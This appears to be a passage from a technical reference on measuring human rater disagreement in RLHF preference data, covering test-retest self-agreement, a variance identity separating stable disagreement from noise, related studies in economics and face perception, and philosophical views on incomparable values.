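| Two annotators, both rating | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two annotators, both choosing | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One annotator, ratings against choices | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

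Annotators agreed with themselves about as often as they agreed with each other, counting only identical verdicts as agreement. The change of format probably makes self-agreement look too low, so this result doesn't show that nearly all the disagreement was noise. Someone who gives two good responses a 4 each may still prefer one when she sees them side by side, and this counts as disagreeing with herself even if she hasn't changed her mind about either response. Dsouza and Kovatchev themselves suspect that the two formats measure different things. It would be fairer to compare one annotator's ratings with the other annotator's choices, so that both figures included the change of format.

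Weighted kappa, which here penalizes opposite preferences more than disagreements over ties, shows a clearer gap. It was 0.50 for annotators against themselves and about 0.40 for annotators against each other. The change of format should have lowered annotators' agreement with themselves, yet it was still higher, so some of the disagreement between annotators was probably lasting. That disagreement need not have been about values, because the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations, and annotators could have stuck to different ones throughout.

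If two annotators disagree about a pair because their values differ, they should tend to disagree about the same pair in both formats. But the size of their disagreement in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other, and the most sharply disputed items overlapped by about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on how researchers set up the task than on the individual items. Noise would also produce this pattern, because noise in both measurements pulls the correlation toward zero. The low correlation therefore can't rule out lasting differences, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that settled values explain most of the disagreement.

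### "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues searched for self-contradiction in two existing datasets, both of which contain scores out of 100 rather than choices between two responses. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, they score how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer a given request. The researchers treated a rater as inconsistent if she scored two similar items at least 15 points apart.

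In PRISM, this happened in 136 of 683 cases, or 20%. But only 65 of the 136 involved the same reply as well as the same prompt, and a rater who scores two different replies differently isn't contradicting herself. In 44 of those 65, both replies also came from the same model, and the scores differed by an average of 35 points. The researchers sorted these 44 cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
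|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no opinion on the question | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a judgement on the spot | 14 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater is confused or not paying attention | 4 | A reply that merely repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
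| Genuine preference that has not settled | 1 | A reply that agrees with a political statement | 63, 85 |

It is hard to think of a value that would make someone give the same greeting 10 points, then 50, then 100. The other cases are also hard to explain by a change in what the rater cares about, such as one rater's scores of 89 and 15 for the same accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache. These cases show that people sometimes contradict themselves by wide margins, even on trivial material.

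The 44 cases do not establish how often raters contradict themselves, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the sample leaves out every repeat on which a rater was consistent. The proportions in the table therefore describe only large inconsistencies and do not show that 57% of ratings are non-attitudes.

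The categories also depend heavily on the researchers' own judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues used the type of content to help decide the category, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. This largely guaranteed the result they offer as evidence that the categories capture something real, which is that all 18 inconsistencies on generic material such as greetings and thanks were classed as non-attitudes. They also matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but not the preceding conversation. The same polite reply might deserve a high score at the start of a chat and a low one after an unanswered question.

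### Inconsistency in harm ratings

PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests with similar meanings. They found seven pairs, which gave 673 comparisons between two scores from the same rater. The scores differed by 15 points or more in 240 of these, or 36%. This figure exaggerates the inconsistency, because in four of the seven pairs the researchers considered one request worse than the other and expected raters to score it higher. The breakdown in the paper's appendix implies that in about 106 of the 240 comparisons, raters gave the higher score to the request the researchers considered worse.

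The other three pairs made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. Scores for these differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%. Two of the pairs had similar rates of large differences, but probably for different reasons. One pair was about how to reverse-engineer an app to find its security weaknesses. The average scores for its two versions were 48 and 49, although 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. The differences in each direction must have roughly cancelled out, as we would expect from noise.

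The other pair was two wordings of a question about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. 24% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, and one rater gave 100 to the first and 0 to the second. But the averages were also far apart, at 80 and 65, so raters as a group found one wording more harmful, perhaps because it mentioned "ignoring alarms". Some raters may have been responding consistently to a difference that the researchers thought unimportant.

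Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent raters gave lower harm ratings. When they divided raters at the median, the more consistent half scored requests 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistent raters are systematically more lenient, developers cannot cancel out their noise by averaging the scores. In simulated panels of five, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

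The researchers grouped requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random selections of that rater's scores. They counted a rater as inconsistent if the scores varied as much within themes as in the random selections. This analysis does not measure whether raters give the same score when they rate the same item again.

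A rater who would always give the same scores can still do badly on this test. Suppose two raters each score five harmless requests at 5. The first rates five requests about violence at 95, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while the second distinguishes between degrees of harm and rates them at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The first rater's inconsistency ratio on the violence theme is close to zero and the second's is roughly 0.8, even if both would give the same scores next week. The second rater also has a lower average harm rating. Strict raters who put everything bad near the top of the scale will therefore tend to look consistent, which could produce much of the correlation even if no raters contradict themselves.

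### Repeated choices between lotteries

Economists have much more data on self-agreement, because they have been asking people to make the same choice twice since at least the 1950s. Many of these experiments, including one by John Hey and Chris Orme in 1994, use pairs of lotteries that offer different chances of winning different sums. Economists have generally found that people often choose differently the second time.

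Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, showed 103 students 37 pairs of lotteries four times each, in random order and never twice in a row, with a chance to win real money. The students made the same choice all four times in 81.2% of cases, but only three students were consistent on every pair. We can convert this to self-agreement on two judgements by picking two of the four showings at random. The two choices match half the time when the four split three to one and a third of the time when they split evenly, so overall self-agreement was between 87% and 91%.

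If preference raters were as consistent as people choosing between lotteries, a 73% agreement rate would leave 14 to 18 percentage points for lasting differences between them, which is a good reason not to assume that all disagreement is noise. But comparing lotteries involves only a few numbers, while comparing two long responses involves reading, checking facts and weighing several qualities at once. Raters probably contradict themselves more often on responses, though we can't tell from the lottery data how much more often.

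The experiments better test whether close comparisons produce noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalyzed a 2017 experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which 80 people saw each pair of lotteries several times. They chose inconsistently in more than 33% of cases when the lotteries had similar expected values and in fewer than 7% when one was clearly better. In their own experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used 20 separate pairs to estimate how much each student valued different lotteries, and again found that students were less consistent on repeated pairs that were closer in value.

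Lasting differences between people can't explain this result, because it compares each person with herself, though such differences could explain why raters agree more when the quality gap is larger. The result isn't circular either, because the estimates of value came from other choices.

### Memory and deliberate switching

A rater who remembers her first answer may repeat it to seem consistent or to save time. Memory would then raise self-agreement without making her judgements less noisy, and disagreement between raters would look more stable than it is. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had only three days to forget answers to questions they themselves had asked, so their self-agreement without the help of memory may have been lower than the measured rate.

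Researchers can make repeats harder to recognize. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants judged 60 pairs of hypothetical kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions, and some pairs came up repeatedly. The researchers switched the patients' left and right positions and changed the order of the facts about them. Researchers could also swap the positions of chatbot responses, although a rater might still recognize a memorable sentence.

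People can contradict themselves even when they almost certainly remember their earlier choice. In one part of Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, participants knew they were seeing the same choice three times in a row. About 71% still gave inconsistent answers at least once, always when the options were similar in value. Agranov and Ortoleva argue that some people like to randomize, while Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think that noise in how people value the options explains most inconsistency when repeats are spread out. A rater who finds two responses equally good might well alternate between them on purpose, but neither explanation requires her values to differ from anyone else's.

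### Changes of mind

A rater may also change her answer for a good reason. She might have learned that a claim in the response was false, or decided that honesty matters more than she had supposed. Treating such changes as noise would understate how much her considered views differ from other people's.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses a design that can help distinguish changes of mind from noise. Its participants also chose between kidney patients, in up to five sessions with up to three days between them. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session. If a participant changes her mind, her answers should switch between sessions and then stay switched. If her answers are noisy, they should go back and forth, even within a single session. A study that shows each scenario only twice can't make this distinction, because either process can produce one answer of A and one of B.

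Even this design is imperfect, because people remember an answer from ten minutes ago better than one from last week. Higher self-agreement within sessions than between them could therefore reflect memory, changes of mind or both. Only 404 of the 1,410 participants gave valid responses in three or more sessions. Those 404 may have been more conscientious than typical raters, which would make self-agreement look too high.

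For most preference pairs, a change in values seems unlikely to explain why a rater chose differently the second time. People do revise their moral views, but it would be surprising if ten people had done so often enough in three days to change a third of their choices about chatbot answers.

### Fatigue and strain

If raters judge the original pairs when they are fresh and the repeats at the end of a long shift, tiredness will lower their self-agreement but not the agreement rate between raters, which comes from the original judgements. Mixing the repeats evenly through the work avoids this bias.

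A shared change of state is more troublesome. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could alter what raters reward. For instance, someone who has spent weeks reading distressing material might come to favor responses that offer immediate emotional reassurance. Suppose raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain raises the chance that they pick the reassuring response by 15 percentage points. Raters then pick that response 3 percentage points more often overall, and collecting more judgements under the same conditions will not remove the bias.

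This would also break the rule that self-agreement is a ceiling on agreement between raters. The rule depends on a rater's noise being independent of her colleagues'. Two stressed raters on the same shift might agree with each other more often than either agrees with herself a month later, when she has rested. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their idea as a hypothesis, and most of the evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. They have no direct evidence that strain changes preference raters' choices.

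### How many repeats a study needs

The existing samples are too small to show how consistent preference raters are with themselves. The 95% interval around the 68% figure in the memory study runs from 57% to 79%, even if we treat all 75 comparisons as independent. A rate of 57% would be not far above chance, while 79% would be higher than the rate at which most pairs of raters agree with each other.

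Better estimates would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 per judgement. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgements and raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250.

The claim that 15 to 20 repeats per rater are enough to estimate an individual's consistency reliably seems optimistic for choices between two responses. If a rater's true self-agreement is 75%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it could easily fail to distinguish a careless rater from a typical one. With all 500 repeats pooled, the margin falls to about 4 points, which is precise enough to compare self-agreement with the agreement rate for the whole group.

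## Separating stable disagreement from noise

Stable disagreement is the disagreement that remains between raters after we remove each rater's noise. In the model set out earlier, we could not separate lasting leanings from noise using the agreement rate, but we can if each rater judges the same pair more than once. Suppose two responses are tied on average, and raters' leanings vary as much as their noise. Two raters then agree half the time, but a rater who judges the pair twice gives the same answer two-thirds of the time. This self-agreement rate would be 50% with no lasting leanings and 100% with no noise.

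*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a more general version of this result that doesn't rely on normal distributions, the Bradley–Terry formula or any other rule that links scores to choices.

### Direction, stable disagreement and ties

Take a single preference pair and record a rater's answer as +1 if she prefers response A, −1 if she prefers B, and 0 if she gives any other answer, such as calling a tie or refusing to choose. Saravanan and colleagues call the zeros non-binary responses. Each rater has a stable type, which covers everything lasting about her that affects her answer. Two numbers describe how a rater of a given type responds to the pair:

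m = the probability that she prefers A minus the probability that she prefers B

a = the probability that she gives a non-binary response

A rater who would prefer A 70% of the time, prefer B 10% of the time and call a tie 20% of the time has an m of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and an a of 0.2. She states a preference in only 1 − a of her answers, so the absolute value of m can't exceed 1 − a.

Three quantities then describe the whole population's response to the pair:

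μ = the average of m (average direction)

τ = the variance of m (stable disagreement)

α = the average of a (the share of non-binary responses)

τ is the variance of raters' tendencies (m), not of their answers. It is 0 if every rater has the same m, and 1 if half the raters always prefer A and the other half always prefer B. Raters who all guess at random give very mixed answers, but τ is 0 because each of them has an m of 0.

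### What single answers leave open

In most preference data, raters have to choose A or B and nobody judges the same pair twice. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater who would otherwise give a non-binary response picks A or B with equal probability. These coin flips add as many votes for A as for B, so they leave the average answer at μ, and

P(a rater chooses A) = (1 + μ) / 2

Neither τ nor α appears in the formula, so two populations with the same μ produce data with the same distribution, however much they differ in other ways. Collecting more answers would only make the estimate of μ more precise. Any test to tell the two populations apart would have error rates that add up to 100%, which is no better than guessing without the data.

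The theorem also specifies which values of τ and α remain possible:

α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Averaging the limit on each rater's m gives the limit on α. The limit on τ follows because m lies between −1 and 1, so m² ≤ |m| ≤ 1 − a, and averaging over raters gives μ² + τ ≤ 1 − α. Every combination within these limits occurs in some possible population. A population of identical raters has a τ of 0, and τ reaches its maximum when each rater always prefers A, always prefers B or always calls a tie. Mixtures of these two kinds of population cover everything in between.

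If 70% of raters choose A, for example, μ is 0.4, but τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84, and up to 60% of the raters' underlying responses could be non-binary.

The same reasoning applies to a whole dataset. Two raters agree on a pair with probability (1 + μ²) / 2, so an agreement rate of 73% means that μ² averages 0.46 across pairs. The average τ could then lie anywhere from 0, where all the disagreement is noise, to 0.54, where there is no noise.

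The theorem treats each pair separately and assumes nothing about how a rater's choices on different pairs are related. Many datasets record which rater gave each answer. If a rater picks the shorter response on 190 out of 200 pairs, we can reasonably guess that she would do so again. But that guess requires an assumption about what the pairs have in common.

### Asking the same rater again

Suppose now that some raters judge the pair twice, and that a rater's two answers are independent apart from her stable type. When we multiply two answers coded as +1 or −1, the product is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. The probability that they differ is therefore

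(1 − average product) / 2

For two different raters, the answers are independent and each averages μ, so the average product is μ². For one rater answering twice, both answers average m, so the product averages m². Across the population, m² averages μ² + τ, because a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This gives

disagreement between raters = (1 − μ²) / 2

disagreement with oneself = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

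and subtracting the second line from the first leaves

disagreement between raters − disagreement with oneself = τ / 2

Because a variance can't be negative, raters' average agreement with each other can't exceed their average agreement with themselves. The identity also holds for averages over many pairs. If raters who agree with each other 73% of the time repeated 80% of their own choices, the gap would be 7 points and the average τ would be 0.14.

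The following example applies the identity to three populations that all split 50/50 on a pair.

| Population | Two raters disagree | A rater disagrees with herself | τ | Ties, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters guess | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Two equal camps choose opposite sides with 90% reliability | 50% | 18% | 0.64 | 0% |
| All raters are indifferent | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

In the population with two camps, m is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for one camp and −0.8 for the other. The average of m is 0 and the average of m² is 0.64, so τ is 0.64. A rater contradicts herself when exactly one of her two answers departs from her camp's preference, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Two randomly chosen raters disagree 50% of the time, and the difference of 32 points is half of τ.

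The agreement rate can be 50% whether annotators are split into stable camps, guessing, or indifferent between the responses. Asking the same annotators to judge the same pairs again identifies the camps, because their members choose consistently, but it can't distinguish guessing from indifference.

### What a tie option adds

If raters can call a tie, the share who do so gives α directly. The option doesn't change μ, the share who prefer A minus the share who prefer B. In the example, the indifferent raters would all call a tie, while the guessers, who report a preference even when they don't have to, would still choose A or B.

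A tie option alone can't distinguish the guessers from the two camps, because both cases produce half A, half B and no ties. Researchers also need repeats to recover all three quantities.

A single tie button also combines different responses. One rater may find two answers equally good, another may think they can't be compared, and a third may not want to answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons for ties and incomparable responses measure the share of each, while a combined button measures only their total. The difference between a tie and an incomparable response matters to philosophers who think some values can't be ranked against each other, but a rater might also press "can't compare" because she didn't understand the question.

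If people can call a tie both times they see a pair, repeats can also show whether the same people keep calling ties. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of research proposals, described earlier, one researcher called far more ties than the other. Repeats could show whether the two consistently differed in how readily they stated a preference.

### What τ does not reveal

Stable disagreement, τ, can be positive even when every rater tends to favor the same response. In a large population split equally between the careful and careless raters from the earlier example, everyone has the same values, but careful raters pick the better response 100% of the time and careless raters pick it 70% of the time. This makes m 1 for careful raters and 0.4 for careless ones, so μ is 0.7 and τ is 0.09. Two raters agree 74.5% of the time, and a rater agrees with herself 79% of the time on average.

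Now suppose that 96% of raters prefer A, 4% prefer B, and each picks the response they prefer 88% of the time. To the nearest percentage point, this population has the same choice shares, agreement rate and self-agreement as the careful and careless raters, even though it contains a real minority who prefer B. Showing the pair a third time would help in principle, because some of that minority would choose B all three times. But only about 3% of all raters would do so, compared with 1.4% in the other population, so detecting the difference would take a large study.

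Even when raters take opposite sides, we can't tell why from τ. Saravanan and colleagues define a rater's type broadly enough to include her values, how she interprets the task, the criteria she applies and her taste in style. They say that τ may reflect lasting differences in values or "stable nuisance factors".

This complicates their proposed use of the measurements. They suggest collecting richer feedback when α is high, personalizing the model when α is low and τ is high, and averaging the answers when both are low. But if τ is high because some raters misread the instructions, personalization would teach the model to repeat that mistake when answering those raters. A developer would need to know the cause of the disagreement before following this rule.

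A τ of 0 is also weak evidence that people share values. One rater might choose a response because it is accurate and another because it is kind. If both choose it every time, τ is 0 on that pair. They might still choose differently on another pair where the accurate response is blunt.

### When repeated answers mislead

The τ/2 identity assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given her type. Memory breaks this assumption. Suppose all raters guess, but on 30% of the repeats they remember their first answer and give it again. They would contradict themselves 35% of the time instead of 50%, and the identity would give a τ of 0.30 in a population with no stable disagreement. Raters who deliberately switch answers for variety would lower the estimate.

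Position habits cause a subtler problem. Saravanan and colleagues treat the order of the two responses as part of the question. If response A is on the left both times, a habit of choosing the left-hand response looks like a lasting preference for A. Suppose that everyone is indifferent, but half of the raters always choose the left-hand response and the other half always choose the right-hand one. With a fixed order, all of them would repeat their choices, and two raters picked at random would disagree about half the time. τ would be 1, wrongly indicating two completely committed camps.

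Always reversing the order on the second showing only partly solves the problem. The same raters would then contradict themselves every time, and the estimate would be −1, which is impossible for a variance. That value would alert researchers to the bias, but a milder bias could go unnoticed and hide real disagreement. Choosing the order at random for every showing removes the effect on average. In this example, raters would agree with themselves half the time and τ would correctly be 0.

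A position habit that all raters share can also distort μ. If all raters are indifferent but choose the left-hand response 70% of the time, a fixed order makes it look as if 70% prefer that response. Saravanan and colleagues show that when we don't know how indifferent raters choose, forced choices no longer identify even μ. Randomizing the order helps here too, because each response then benefits from the habit equally often.

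Researchers should also measure the agreement rate and self-agreement on the same pairs, with the same kind of raters. If they repeat only the pairs that raters found difficult, self-agreement will be low, and comparing it with the agreement rate for the whole dataset will make τ look too small.

### Estimates from small samples

To estimate τ for one pair, researchers can take the average product of the repeated answers and subtract the square of the average single answer. This estimate is too low by (1 − μ²) / n on average, where n is the number of single answers. If five raters judge a pair on which the population is evenly split, the bias is 0.2, which is large for a quantity that can't exceed 1.

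The bias arises because squaring the average compares each answer with itself as well as with the others. Comparing only answers from different raters removes the bias. Saravanan and colleagues give an equivalent correction, which replaces the squared average, x², with (nx² − 1) / (n − 1). The corrected estimate for a single pair can be negative by chance. An average over pairs should include these negative values, because setting them to zero would push it up.

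Random error is a bigger obstacle. With 20 repeats of one pair in a population of guessers, the average product alone has a 95% margin of error of about 0.44. Saravanan and colleagues calculate that about 9,000 repeats and 36,000 single answers would guarantee a 95% chance that their rule classifies one pair correctly, if the pair's τ and α are both at least 0.13 from the cutoffs. These figures come from cautious bounds, so fewer would usually be enough, but preference datasets typically have only a handful of raters per pair. The paper's tests use simulated raters, with 512 single answers per pair.

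Estimating an average over many pairs is more realistic. Suppose the agreement rate is 73% and self-agreement is 80% on 500 independent repeats. The estimate of τ would be 0.14, give or take 0.07, because the identity doubles the margin of error on self-agreement. The real margin would be wider, since the agreement rate has its own error and repeats from the same rater aren't fully independent.

Pooling pairs incorrectly can make raters who all agree appear to disagree. Suppose every rater always picks the better response, which is A on half the pairs and B on the other half. If we calculate one covariance between first and second answers across all the pairs, it will be 1, although nobody disagrees. Averaging the disagreement rates over pairs and then applying the identity gives the correct value, 0.

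The average τ also doesn't show which pairs people disagree on. An average of 0.14 could come from mild stable disagreement on every pair, or from a τ of 0.70 on a fifth of the pairs and zero on the rest. Researchers with enough repeats could estimate τ separately for different kinds of prompt, such as political questions and coding tasks.

### Private and shared taste in faces

Psychologists had already used repeated judgements to study which faces people find attractive. In *Once More*, Hönekopp (2006) criticized researchers for relying on Cronbach's alpha to claim that people largely agree about this. Alpha indicates how closely one group's average ratings would match those of another group of the same size. With 80 judges, it reaches 0.90 even if any two judges' ratings correlate at only 0.10.

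The face researchers inferred shared taste from reliable averages. The argument from low agreement is almost the reverse, since it goes from unreliable individual choices to different values. Hönekopp pointed out that low agreement can't settle whether taste is shared either, because it has to be compared with how well judges agree with themselves.

Hönekopp used generalizability theory, a statistical framework that divides the variation in ratings by source. Some faces get higher ratings from everyone, which reflects shared taste, and some judges rate every face higher. A rater-by-item effect occurs when a particular judge consistently rates a particular face higher or lower than these tendencies predict. Hönekopp treated this effect as private taste. It is the counterpart of τ for ratings, and separating it from random error also requires judges to rate the same faces more than once.

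In three experiments, judges rated photographs on a scale from 1 to 7, then rated them again a week later. The agreement figures are correlations, and the last column shows private taste as a share of private and shared taste combined.

| Judges and faces | Agreement between judges | Agreement with oneself | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 white judges, 77 white faces | 0.40 and 0.39 | 0.74 | 49% |
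| 31 Asian, Black and white judges, 60 Asian, Black and white faces | 0.31 and 0.34 | 0.72 | 56% |
| 100 students, 54 white faces | 0.43 and 0.42 | 0.73 | 44% |

Judges agreed with themselves much more than with each other, which means much of their disagreement was stable. This pattern would support a claim that preference raters have lasting differences.

However, the private share depends heavily on which faces the judges see. When Hönekopp kept only the half of the faces with middling average ratings, the private share rose to 84%, and when he kept only the top and bottom quarters, it fell to 35%. The variance from private taste was similar in both sets, at 0.64 for the middling faces and 0.68 for the others, but the variance from shared taste rose from 0.13 for the middling faces to 1.26 for the others.

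For preference pairs in random order, the corresponding private share is τ / (μ² + τ), with both quantities averaged over pairs. An agreement rate of 73% and self-agreement of 80% would give 0.14 / (0.46 + 0.14), or 23%. If a developer switched to comparing very similar responses, μ² would fall and the private share could rise sharply, even if the raters' tastes differed as much as before. Studies should therefore report τ as well as the share.

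Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) also applied the method in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*. They had 95 women rate abstract artworks and faces, and found that private taste made up 75% of taste in the art and 40% in the faces.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* compares self-agreement with agreement between raters for several judgements about unfamiliar faces. For gender, the correlation was 0.87 for self-agreement and 0.79 between raters, which leaves little stable disagreement. For dominance, it was 0.62 for self-agreement and only 0.37 between raters, so people evidently have lasting differences over how dominant a stranger looks. These are differences in how people perceive a face, and not obviously in what they think matters.

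Choosing between two responses avoids one ambiguity of rating scales. A judge who gives every face a low rating may find the faces less attractive than other judges do, or she may use the scale differently, so *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* leaves such overall differences out of its estimate of individual taste. A harsh rater comparing two responses is harsh on both, so her harshness usually doesn't affect which one she chooses.

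### A broader meaning of "noise"

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use similar categories in their book *Noise*, but they use the word "noise" more broadly. Level noise is variation in how lenient judges are overall, and pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. ReadinGraphics's summary of the book divides pattern noise into stable pattern noise, which comes from a person's lasting beliefs, biases, values and experience, and occasion noise, which is random. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, illustrates occasion noise with a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

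Occasion noise is close to what this reference calls noise, but stable pattern noise is a form of stable disagreement. Preference data can therefore be "noisy" in the book's sense even if each rater would give the same answers again.

The broader usage makes sense for the judgements the book is about. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that noise is unwanted variability in professional judgements, and gave the example of two doctors who reach different diagnoses, at least one of which must be wrong. When a question has a correct answer, even perfectly consistent disagreement is a problem. But people who disagree about a preference pair often also disagree about whether it has a correct answer, and calling all disagreement noise assumes that it does.

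### The disagreement deconvolution

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to remove noise from individual labels so that only stable opinions remained. They studied programs that classify online comments as toxic or news as misinformation. Developers usually tested such programs against the majority label, which ignores everyone in the minority. Gordon and colleagues wanted to compare the programs' output with each person's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they judged the item many times, attentively and without remembering their earlier answers.

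They estimate the probability p that an answer differs from the rater's primary label. With two options, a rater contradicts herself when exactly one of her two answers is a departure, so her self-disagreement rate r is

r = 2p(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

For the two camps in the earlier example, r is 0.18 and p is 0.10, which recovers their 90% reliability. The method then corrects the observed share of raters who gave a label, q:

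corrected share = (q − p) / (1 − 2p)

If 30% of raters call a comment toxic and each rater has a 10% chance of mistakenly giving the opposite label (p = 0.10), the corrected share is (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10), or 25%. The correction shrinks the minority because some of its votes were mistakes by raters who usually side with the majority. If the formula gives a negative share, the method sets it to zero.

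Much disagreement remained after this correction for inconsistent labeling. Developers had reported scores of up to 0.95 for programs that detect toxic comments, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Gordon and colleagues calculated that even a program that always matched the majority label would score only 0.73 against individuals' primary labels, the ones each person would give most often if asked repeatedly. This is good evidence that people differ consistently over which comments are toxic, though some may have been using different definitions of "toxic".

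The method makes stronger assumptions than the τ/2 identity. It requires everyone to have a primary label and applies the same error rate to everyone who judges an item. If all raters guess, r and p are both 0.5 and the correction divides by zero, whereas the identity gives a τ of 0. The identity also allows some raters to be more reliable than others, although it then can't be used to work out how many people are on each side.

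Gordon and colleagues also offer a way to estimate p without repeats, which would be useful for the many preference datasets that have none. They use an algorithm like those that recommend films to find groups of people who label items similarly and predict each person's labels. They then treat the prediction errors as an estimate of p. In the toxicity data, repeats gave an average p of 0.122. The algorithm gave 0.222 when tested on labels left out of the fitting, and 0.163 on the labels used to fit it. Gordon and colleagues recommend using the labels from the fitting because that estimate was closer to the one from repeats.

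Both estimates were too high by that standard. The algorithm can predict opinions that a person shares with a group, but it tends to count settled opinions that only that person holds as errors. Applied to preference data, it could therefore misclassify a rater's unusual but consistent choices as noise.

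## When a rater has no settled preference

Gordon and colleagues' correction assumes that every rater has a primary label, but on some preference pairs she may have no settled answer. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her father's cancer has spread and asks what to expect. One reply opens frankly, with survival figures. The other opens gently, with sympathy, and offers the figures if she wants them. A rater who must pick one could be in any of four positions:

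- She finds the replies equally good.
- She finds neither better but wouldn't call them equal, because candor and comfort are too different to weigh precisely. Philosophers call such options incomparable or "on a par".
- She has no opinion about how a chatbot should break bad news, so her answer is a non-attitude.
- She had no opinion beforehand but forms one as she reads.

In all four cases the dataset records a vote for one reply. A tie button would show only how often raters decline to choose (the share α).

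### The small-improvement test

If two options are exactly equal, even the smallest improvement to one makes it better than the other. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls the argument based on this fact the Small-Improvement Argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but Raz thinks it need not be. In Chang's version, the choice is between law and philosophy, and the improvement is an extra $1,000 for the lawyer.

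For the two replies about cancer, the improvement could be adding a specialist nurse's phone number to the frank reply. Suppose raters prefer the frank reply with the number to the one without it 90% of the time.

| Comparison | If the original replies are equal | If they are incomparable or on a par |
|---|---|---|
| Frank against gentle | 50% choose frank | Could be 50% |
| Frank with number against frank | 90% choose the number | 90% choose the number |
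| Frank with number against gentle | 90% choose frank with number | Could still be 50% |

The 90% in the last row follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Adding the phone number raises the frank reply's score by 2.2 logits, and the gentle reply has the same score as the original frank one, so the improved reply must score 2.2 logits higher than both. No set of three scores can produce the right-hand column.

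A result near 50% would still be weaker evidence of incomparability than it looks. Raters probably compare the frank and gentle replies less reliably than two versions of the frank reply, because the frank and gentle replies differ throughout, while the two versions differ in one line. With ten times as much noise as in that one-line comparison, the phone number would add only 0.22 logits, so raters would choose the improved reply only 55% of the time if the originals were exactly equal. Even reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 400 independent judgements.

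The test also cannot distinguish incomparability from having no opinion. A rater who has never thought about how to break bad news can see that a phone number is useful and still have no view on whether to be frank or gentle.

Some philosophers object to this argument that one career is better, or the two are equal, and we can't tell which. Chang replies with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. A slightly more fragrant tea might taste better to you than the original tea without tasting better than the coffee, and you probably know what tastes better to you. This reply works for preference pairs only if the rater is told to choose the response she likes more. If she is told to choose the one that would help the user more, she could easily be wrong.

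John Broome and others think "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, and that hard comparisons are borderline cases. Chang argues instead for a fourth relation, parity, alongside better, worse and equal. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. If no small step along the series can make a comparable pair incomparable, Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too, even if neither is more creative and they aren't equal. Chang accepts that this reasoning resembles the puzzle in which removing one hair at a time never makes a man bald, but argues that it is different.

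Raters with the same values might also choose differently because the two options are on a par. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an analysis by Wlodek Rabinowicz on which two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either. On this analysis, neither rater would be making a mistake.

### Conflicting values in one person

Suppose every rater cares about both honesty and kindness and finds the two replies on a par. One day a rater picks the frank reply because she has been thinking about a doctor who misled her. A week later she picks the gentle one because a friend has just had bad news. If raters are equally likely to pick either reply each time, two raters agree on half of such pairs, each rater repeats half of her own choices, and τ is 0.

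When a rater contradicts herself, there is less reason to think that low agreement reflects differences between people. Value pluralism in the philosopher's sense could still be true, because each rater may hold two basic values that conflict.

A rater's self-contradictions are not good evidence that there are several basic values, since raters also contradict themselves when they are tired. Even real incomparability would not show this kind of pluralism. Someone can believe in several basic values and still think they can always be weighed against each other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that incomparability may be compatible with a single basic value. John Stuart Mill, for example, thought pleasures differed in quality as well as quantity, so two pleasures might be incomparable even if pleasure were the only basic value.

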